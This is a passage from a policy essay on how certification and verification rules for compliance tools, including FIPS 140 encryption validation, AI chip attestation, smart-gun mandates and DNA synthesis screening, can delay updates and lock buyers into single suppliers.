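For three decades, the United States has required federal agencies to use certified technology when they encrypt sensitive unclassified information. Under a standard called FIPS 140, the cryptographic module, which is the part of a product that encrypts data, signs messages and generates keys, must be validated. The requirement also applies to many defence contractors and to the cloud companies that serve the government. NIST, which runs the validation programme with Canada's cyber security agency, treats data encrypted by an unvalidated module as unencrypted.

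A vendor chooses and pays an accredited laboratory to test its module, much as Gujarat's factories chose their pollution auditors. The laboratory then sends a report to NIST, whose staff review it. By 2024 hundreds of modules were waiting for this review, and waits of more than a year were common. NIST tried to shorten the queue by issuing interim certificates after a lighter review. These certificates are valid for two years instead of five.

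OpenSSL, free software that protects a large share of the world's websites, went through such a wait. Its developers submitted the module from version 3.1.2 in late 2023, and NIST validated it in March 2025. Within days, support for the 3.1 series ended. Users could combine the validated module with a newer version of the rest of the software, but by then the module's code was more than a year and a half old.

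The delay favors companies that already hold a certificate. Firms such as SafeLogic sell validated modules that other vendors can build into their products, so a small company can sell to the government without joining the queue itself. The module's buyer then depends on the supplier to keep the certificate valid.

Security updates are a harder problem because a certificate covers only a particular version of a module, so a vendor that fixes a flaw has an uncertified version. An agency may then have to choose between a validated module with a known flaw and a repaired one that doesn't meet the rule. NIST has a faster review for urgent fixes, but it still takes time. In January 2025 FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for federal agencies, adopted a policy that lets providers use patched versions of validated modules before the patch has its own certificate. The concession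 was sensible, but it came almost thirty years after NIST began validating modules.

Vendors have also left faults alone to keep a certificate. In December 2013 OpenSSL's developers disclosed that a bug had prevented their version of Dual_EC_DRBG, the suspect random number generator, from working at all, even though the module had passed validation. They decided not to repair the bug, which in this case protected users, partly because changing a validated module took so much money and effort.

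An AI rule that required validated attestation hardware would probably cause worse delays. Nvidia releases a new generation of chips about once a year, so a review as long as OpenSSL's would end after the next generation had arrived. Firmware changes even more often. If Nvidia revoked an old version before the government had validated the new one, Rimbaline could have no lawful way to run its chips. FIPS 140 shows that a government can sustain a validation scheme for decades and improve encryption products in general, but it covers modules with a fairly settled job, while the software on an AI server changes all the time.

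### One root of trust

Researchers have defeated attestation on several makers' chips. A false report with a genuine signature looks the same as a true one, so a regulator that relied on attestation alone might not detect it. Once the weakness became public, the regulator would also have to doubt earlier reports from every chip of that design and could not easily tell which were false.

Makers usually respond to a flaw by revoking certificates and issuing new firmware. If they revoke too widely, honest operators lose their proof of compliance, as Nikon's photographers lost theirs. A flaw in the silicon itself may be impossible to repair, and data centres keep their chips for years. Buyers of a rival's chips would be unaffected, but if a rule accepted only one maker's root certificate, everyone would have to wait for that maker to respond.

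Attestation is also less suited to enforcing export controls than to ordinary business use. Chipmakers designed it mainly to protect customers from the cloud company's software, and they generally don't promise that it will withstand an attacker who has physical possession of the machine, as a smuggler does. The IETF warns that physical possession of a device makes a number of attacks possible. A successful attack might cost more than it is worth when a bank is using attestation to check its chatbot, but the expense would be small for a state that wants thousands of banned chips.

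In 2017, researchers found that an Infineon security chip certified under both FIPS 140 and an international scheme generated weak keys. About 760,000 Estonian identity cards relied on the chip. The government suspended the cards' certificates that November, and people had to update their cards before they could use them online again. The update was possible only because the chip also supported a second signature method that the flaw didn't affect.

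### Open designs

One response is to publish the design of the part that holds the keys. OpenTitan, a project led by Google and the British non-profit lowRISC, has produced an open design for a security chip that anyone can inspect or manufacture. Caliptra, which AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia started in 2022, is an open design for a block that goes inside a larger processor and measures its software. If several chipmakers use the same block, a regulator can write one procedure for checking their reports instead of one for each company.

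An open design makes hidden flaws easier to find, but it doesn't prove that the factory followed it. Even with an open design, the maker will usually still certify the finished chip's key. Nvidia's participation in Caliptra therefore makes its chips easier to examine but doesn't end its control over their identity.

*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) describes a newer method that doesn't need the chip maker's key. It identifies a particular chip by tiny differences in the timing of its memory, which a customer can measure without special hardware or administrator rights. It also checks a claimed location against network evidence and rejects claims that don't fit. The method can expose a false claim more easily than it can confirm a true one, so it would suit a customer trying to catch a dishonest cloud company better than a regulator who needs proof of compliance.

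None of these designs is yet enough for an international agreement. China is unlikely to accept reports that rest on an American company's root certificate, given its suspicions about the H20, and the United States would have the same doubts about a Chinese one. Each side could add its own security chip to a server and accept only reports signed by both chips. Neither government could then forge a report alone, but both would still have to trust the AI chip itself, which for now usually comes from one company.

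## How dependence on one supplier hardens and how rules can prevent it

Buyers of advanced AI chips have few makers to choose from. A company choosing tests, compliance software or a certifier often has several options at first but finds it hard to switch later. Economists explain this with switching costs and network effects, the subjects of Klemperer's *Network Effects and Switching Costs* (2005).

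### How buyers get stuck

A buyer faces a switching cost when changing sellers would mean repeating an investment that works only with its current one. The current seller can then charge more than a newcomer would. Sellers know this, so they compete for new customers with low introductory prices and raise them later. In the simplest models, the early discount exactly offsets the later overcharge. Klemperer doubts that the outcome is usually this benign, since most models predict higher profits for sellers and a loss for society, but he concedes that there is little convincing evidence from real markets. A company that must comply by a fixed date is also in a weak position to hold out for a discount.

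Safety grades have network effects, meaning they become more useful as more people adopt them. If more banks ask for an AILuminate grade, more chatbot companies will get one, and then other banks will find it practical to ask too.

Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner showed in *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation* (1985) how an industry can get stuck with an old standard. Suppose two chatbot companies would both gain by switching to a better safety test together, but either would lose customers by switching alone. If neither knows how much the other wants to switch, each may wait for the other to go first, and both keep the old test. In the model, they can avoid this by telling each other what they want, and a standards committee can help them do that. But a committee can take a very long time to agree when its members want different replacements.

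In 1985 Michael Katz and Carl Shapiro showed that companies with large networks tend to resist making their products compatible with those of smaller rivals, even when compatibility would benefit society. In 1986 they showed that a technology with an owner can beat a better one without an owner, because the owner can sell below cost at first and recover the money later. Nobody has the same reason to subsidise free test software such as Inspect.

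People can easily blame lock-in for too much. The standard example is the QWERTY keyboard, which some economists say survived only because typists had already learned it. Others dispute that the rival Dvorak layout was much better. Staying with an old product is a mistake only if the new one's advantages outweigh the cost of changing.

### When Siftwell would change its software

Siftwell, the invented maker of CV-ranking software, tests for bias and keeps its logs with an invented program called Quillstone. Quillstone costs €60,000 a year, and a rival program that does the same job costs €42,000. Siftwell expects to need such a program for another three years, so staying with Quillstone would cost it an extra €54,000.

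Changing would cost €30,000, made up of €25,000 to rerun old tests and rewrite the technical documents and €5,000 to train staff. Siftwell should therefore change. Leaving aside interest, it saves money by changing whenever

yearly premium × years remaining > cost of changing.

With three years remaining, it should leave Quillstone at any premium above €10,000 a year.

Now suppose the European Commission used its power to require outside assessment of recruitment software, and the assessor had to reapprove Siftwell's evidence whenever the program that produced it changed. The assessor charges €20,000 and takes four months, during which Siftwell cannot release new versions of its product and loses €10,000 a month in profit. Switching programs would now cost €90,000, so Siftwell stays with Quillstone. Quillstone's owner could raise the price from €60,000 to almost €72,000 before Siftwell had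 a reason to leave.

| Rule | Cost of changing program | Yearly premium above which Siftwell changes |
|---|---|---|
| No reapproval | €30,000 | €10,000 |
| Reapproval, with releases on hold for four months | €90,000 | €30,000 |
| Reapproval, with the old approval valid in the meantime | €64,000 | about €21,300 |
| Change when the old approval expires | €5,000 | about €1,700 |

In the third row, Siftwell pays for both programs for four months, which adds €14,000 but avoids the lost profit. In the last row, it has to repeat the tests, pay the assessor and wait no matter which program it uses, so training is the only added cost of choosing the rival.

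The calculation leaves out the job applicants. Suppose the rival program cost the same as Quillstone but found nine out of ten biased rankings, while Quillstone found six. Applicants would benefit if Siftwell switched, but Siftwell would have to pay for the switch. As long as the assessor accepts Quillstone's reports, Siftwell has no financial reason to buy the better program.

### Approved versions and newer threats

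This problem is worse in AI than in most safety fields because the tools become outdated quickly. Companies that make DNA to order, for example, screen orders so that nobody can buy parts of a dangerous virus. According to The Scientist, most current systems compare an order with databases of known pathogens and toxins, and they become less reliable when AI can redesign a sequence while preserving its dangerous function. The screening software could keep passing a test made of known sequences while catching fewer real threats.

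Using AI to redesign dangerous proteins may still be harder than it sounds. *Biosecurity for Synthetic Nucleic Acid Sequences* describes NIST's work with Microsoft and the DNA maker Twist, which used harmless proteins as stand-ins for dangerous ones. The AI-redesigned proteins had a similar predicted structure to the originals but did not necessarily still work.

A tool maker can update its product to respond to new threats, but approval usually covers one version, as it does for validated encryption. New Jersey's rules for guns that only their owners can fire require a new decision for any change to an approved design. That is tolerable for a gun, whose design may stay the same for years, but not for an AI classifier that its maker retrains several times a year.

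Regulators have reason to check updates because a retrained model can be worse than its predecessor. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a compromise for medical devices. Since the end of 2022, a manufacturer can ask it to approve a plan for future changes along with the device, and can then make those changes without a new application. The FDA has to trust the manufacturer to carry out the agreed tests, and the plan covers only foreseen changes.

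### A duty that one product could trigger

A badly designed rule can also keep suppliers out of the market altogether. In 2002 New Jersey wanted to encourage smart guns, which fire only for an authorised user. The New Jersey Legislature's *Chapter 130* let makers use fingerprints, radio tags or any other method that worked. But it treated smart guns as available once one manufacturer had delivered one production model to one dealer in any American state. About three years after the state's attorney general reported this, New Jersey's dealers would have had to stop selling nearly all other handguns to the public.

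Selling the first smart gun would therefore have started the countdown to a ban on ordinary handguns. MPR News' *A New Jersey law that's kept smart guns off shelves nationwide* (2014) reports that a shop in California and another in Maryland announced plans to stock a German smart gun, then dropped the plans after many angry calls. The Maryland shop's co-owner said he had received death threats. The law's sponsor, state senator Loretta Weinberg, conceded that it had hindered the technology it was meant to promote.

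In 2019 the state replaced the ban with a milder rule. The New Jersey Legislature's *Senate, No. 101* (2019) requires every gun dealer to offer at least one approved smart gun within 60 days of the first one joining an official roster, so a single product can still trigger the duty. The chief executive of Biofire, which makes a gun with fingerprint and face recognition, told The Trace (2023) that his company would never apply to join the roster, because forcing shops to stock its gun would turn them against it.

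Biofire did apply in Maryland, which approved its gun in December 2024. A listing there only permits shops to sell the gun. Biofire avoided a New Jersey listing, which would oblige more than 300 shops to stock a smart gun, because it needs those shops' goodwill. SawStop, by contrast, wanted a mandate because rival saw makers would have had to pay it.

Three smart guns were on sale in the United States by June 2026, according to the Maryland Handgun Roster Board's *Status of Personalized Handgun Technology* (2026). The board sees evidence that New Jersey's mandate had worked against its own goal, since this progress roughly coincided with the mandate's repeal. The timing is only suggestive. The German gun had serious faults of its own, including a safety mechanism that people could disable with magnets, and no large gun maker has returned to the technology since the repeal.

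A safer rule makes a product compulsory only once competing suppliers offer it. California's car pollution law of 1960 required exhaust controls only after a state board had certified at least two devices. In 1964 the board certified four, all from independent parts makers. The car manufacturers had said they could not be ready before the 1967 models, but they then fitted their own systems to the 1966 models. The rule worked partly because the parts makers stood to gain customers once the controls became compulsory.

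Waiting for two suppliers delays the rule, and people go without protection if the second one never comes. An industry that dislikes the rule also has a reason to discourage the second supplier. A fixed final date for the rule to take effect would limit that danger, provided the regulator can excuse companies that cannot buy what they need. The regulator must also check that the suppliers are really independent. Two image detectors that rely on the same hash list, or two saw brakes that need the same patent, do little to protect a buyer from dependence on one source. The FRONTIER Act, the American bill on AI verifiers, would start the compliance period with only one verifier.

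### Free and paid tools for screening DNA

DNA companies have had much more choice than gun shops. *Competitive Compliance* (Hovde, Weathers and Franz, 2026) lists three free, open-source screening tools, including the Common Mechanism from the non-profit IBBIS, and three established commercial suppliers.

The paid tools still sell because screening software costs less than the skilled staff who review the orders it flags. A paid tool that raises fewer false alarms may therefore save more than its licence costs. A small company with few orders may do well with a free one.

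American policy at first let DNA companies choose their own screening tools. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's summary, the 2024 framework for companies selling to federally funded researchers allowed commercial services, open-source software or programs the companies had written themselves, as long as the software met NIST standards where suitable ones existed. A performance rule like this left companies unsure how much screening was enough, and nearly all the DNA companies and scientists whom Hovde and colleagues interviewed said that this uncertainty was the biggest cost of screening.

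The framework was due to require companies, from 13 October 2026, to catch sequences that are dangerous because of what they do, even if they don't resemble anything on an official list. Ram (2026) wrote in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, eleven days before that date, that the government had still not issued the guidance meant to make this workable.

On 5 November the White House replaced the framework. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, federally funded researchers will have to buy from certified suppliers, which must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of DNA) with a tool that NIST has verified. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

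The new policy makes it clearer to DNA companies what is good enough, but it also makes NIST a gatekeeper. NIST will verify the tools and maintain the list of dangerous sequences, subject to available funding. If it had verified only one tool by October 2027, all suppliers with federally funded customers would depend on that tool, even if others were for sale. Requiring at least two verified tools before suppliers have to use one would reduce this risk, as it did with California's exhaust devices.

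Having a choice of screening tools doesn't make companies use one. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026) report in *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* that only a small fraction of more than 700 known DNA providers worldwide have publicly identifiable screening. The American policy doesn't cover companies that sell only to private customers, although bills in both chambers of Congress would go further.

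The Common Mechanism is an open reference implementation, a free working program that meets a rule's requirements. *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), which introduces it, lists the cost of developing tools among the barriers to screening. A free program also limits what commercial suppliers can charge, because their customers can switch to it. But somebody has to pay to maintain free programs, and the maintainers of Inspect's test collection have struggled to fund that work. Open screening code may also let an attacker check in private whether an order would pass screening.

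### Patent terms, expiry dates and other proof

A regulator can refuse to cite a standard unless the owners of the necessary patents license them for free. The British government has applied such a rule to its own computer systems since 2012. In 2014 it chose the royalty-free OpenDocument Format for sharing editable documents, although Microsoft had argued for including its own format. The condition has little downside while an AI safety measure has no known patents, but once valuable patents exist, the committee may have to settle for a worse technique. Like the W3C's royalty-free promise, the condition doesn't bind patent owners who took no part in writing the standard, so the regulator should search for patents before citing it.

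Expiry dates on approvals give buyers a regular chance to change supplier, as the last row of Siftwell's table illustrates. The new DNA policy requires a review at least every four years, and the consultants who studied Ofcom's scheme for detection tools proposed four-year accreditations. Four years is a long time for software that has to recognise AI-made material. Shorter periods mean more fees and more work for assessors, and if many approvals expire together, a queue can form like the one for European medical devices. Regulators can reduce this by staggering the dates. An expiry date helps buyers only if a rival tool is already approved by then, so suppliers must be able to submit new tools at any time.

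Rules can also let a company prove compliance in another way. The EU's aviation safety agency publishes acceptable ways of meeting its rules, and an airline may propose a different one if it can show that the alternative meets the same rule. The AI Act similarly lets a provider replace common specifications, the Commission's substitute for missing standards, with an equivalent solution.

The authority needs engineers who can judge an unfamiliar method. The company has to pay for the evidence, so small companies will use the right less often than large ones. Without a deadline for the authority's answer, the right may be of little use to anyone, since Siftwell lost more money from waiting than from the assessor's fee.

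Under New Jersey's 2019 law, a gun maker can propose an accredited independent laboratory to test its gun, and if none is approved or available, the State Police do the testing. A shortage of private testers therefore cannot block an application, but the state has to keep the necessary staff and equipment, even if few companies ever need them.

### What a single method does better

Every additional route to compliance makes results harder to compare. Suppose Siftwell has three large customers and each accepts a different bias test. If every test costs €25,000, Siftwell spends €75,000 to answer much the same question three times, and the customers still cannot compare its results with those of a competitor that took other tests. If all three accepted the same test, Siftwell would save €50,000. The saving matters more to a company with forty employees than to a large one.

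When there are several tests, companies can also look for the easiest, as they can with competing rating agencies and AI verifiers. Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025) similarly argue in *Aiming for AI Interoperability* that consistent rules across countries make it easier for new companies to enter a market and harder for multinational ones to shop for a lenient regulator. Google, whose charitable arm paid for the report, would benefit from simpler rules, but so would Siftwell.

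Hovde and colleagues conclude that one clear screening standard would help small DNA companies, and find the fear of regulatory capture largely unpersuasive. They argue that four large DNA companies compete fiercely in the bulk market, that smaller ones specialise, and that free tools keep the cost of screening low. This is a good answer to the worry that big DNA makers will use the rule to shut out small ones, but it does not cover capture by the companies that supply the screening tools, which becomes more likely once every tool needs official verification. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, also favours enforceable requirements but lists regulatory capture among the main policy challenges. She recommends a larger industry of outside screening companies, ISO standards and NIST benchmarks.

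The arguments for a single method mostly support a common test, which does not require everyone to buy the same tool. Klemperer similarly recommends a cautious presumption in favour of compatible products, which give buyers the benefits of a large network without tying them to one seller. DNA companies already have a common test. Since August 2025 NIST has supplied a new set of 1,000 sequences every month, with 200 dangerous, 200 harmless and 600 unscored. Each company labels the sequences with any software it chooses and returns the labels.

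To pass, a company must flag more than 95 per cent of the dangerous sequences and correctly label more than 75 per cent of all graded sequences. It can therefore miss at most nine of the 200 dangerous sequences. A company that caught all 200 could wrongly flag 99 of the 200 harmless ones and still pass, so the test allows many more false alarms than misses. In July 2026 the median company flagged 96.75 per cent of the dangerous sequences.

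Because NIST changes the sequences each month, companies gain little by memorising them. It also removes harmless sequences that DNA companies and non-profits point out, so outsiders can influence a test that a public body owns. But a company could pass the test and still sell dangerous DNA to the wrong customer. In 2025 NIST placed twelve orders for DNA that contained fragments of viruses, including the smallpox virus. Suppliers followed up on nine of the orders before delivering. They filled the other three without any follow-up, in some cases possibly because they recognised NIST as a legitimate customer.

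Public ownership has not removed every conflict of interest. NIST distributes the monthly test through three partners, and two of them, IBBIS and SecureDNA, make screening tools that DNA companies could use to take the test. Both offer their tools free, so they have less to gain than a commercial seller would, but a rival tool maker could fairly ask NIST to distribute the test directly.
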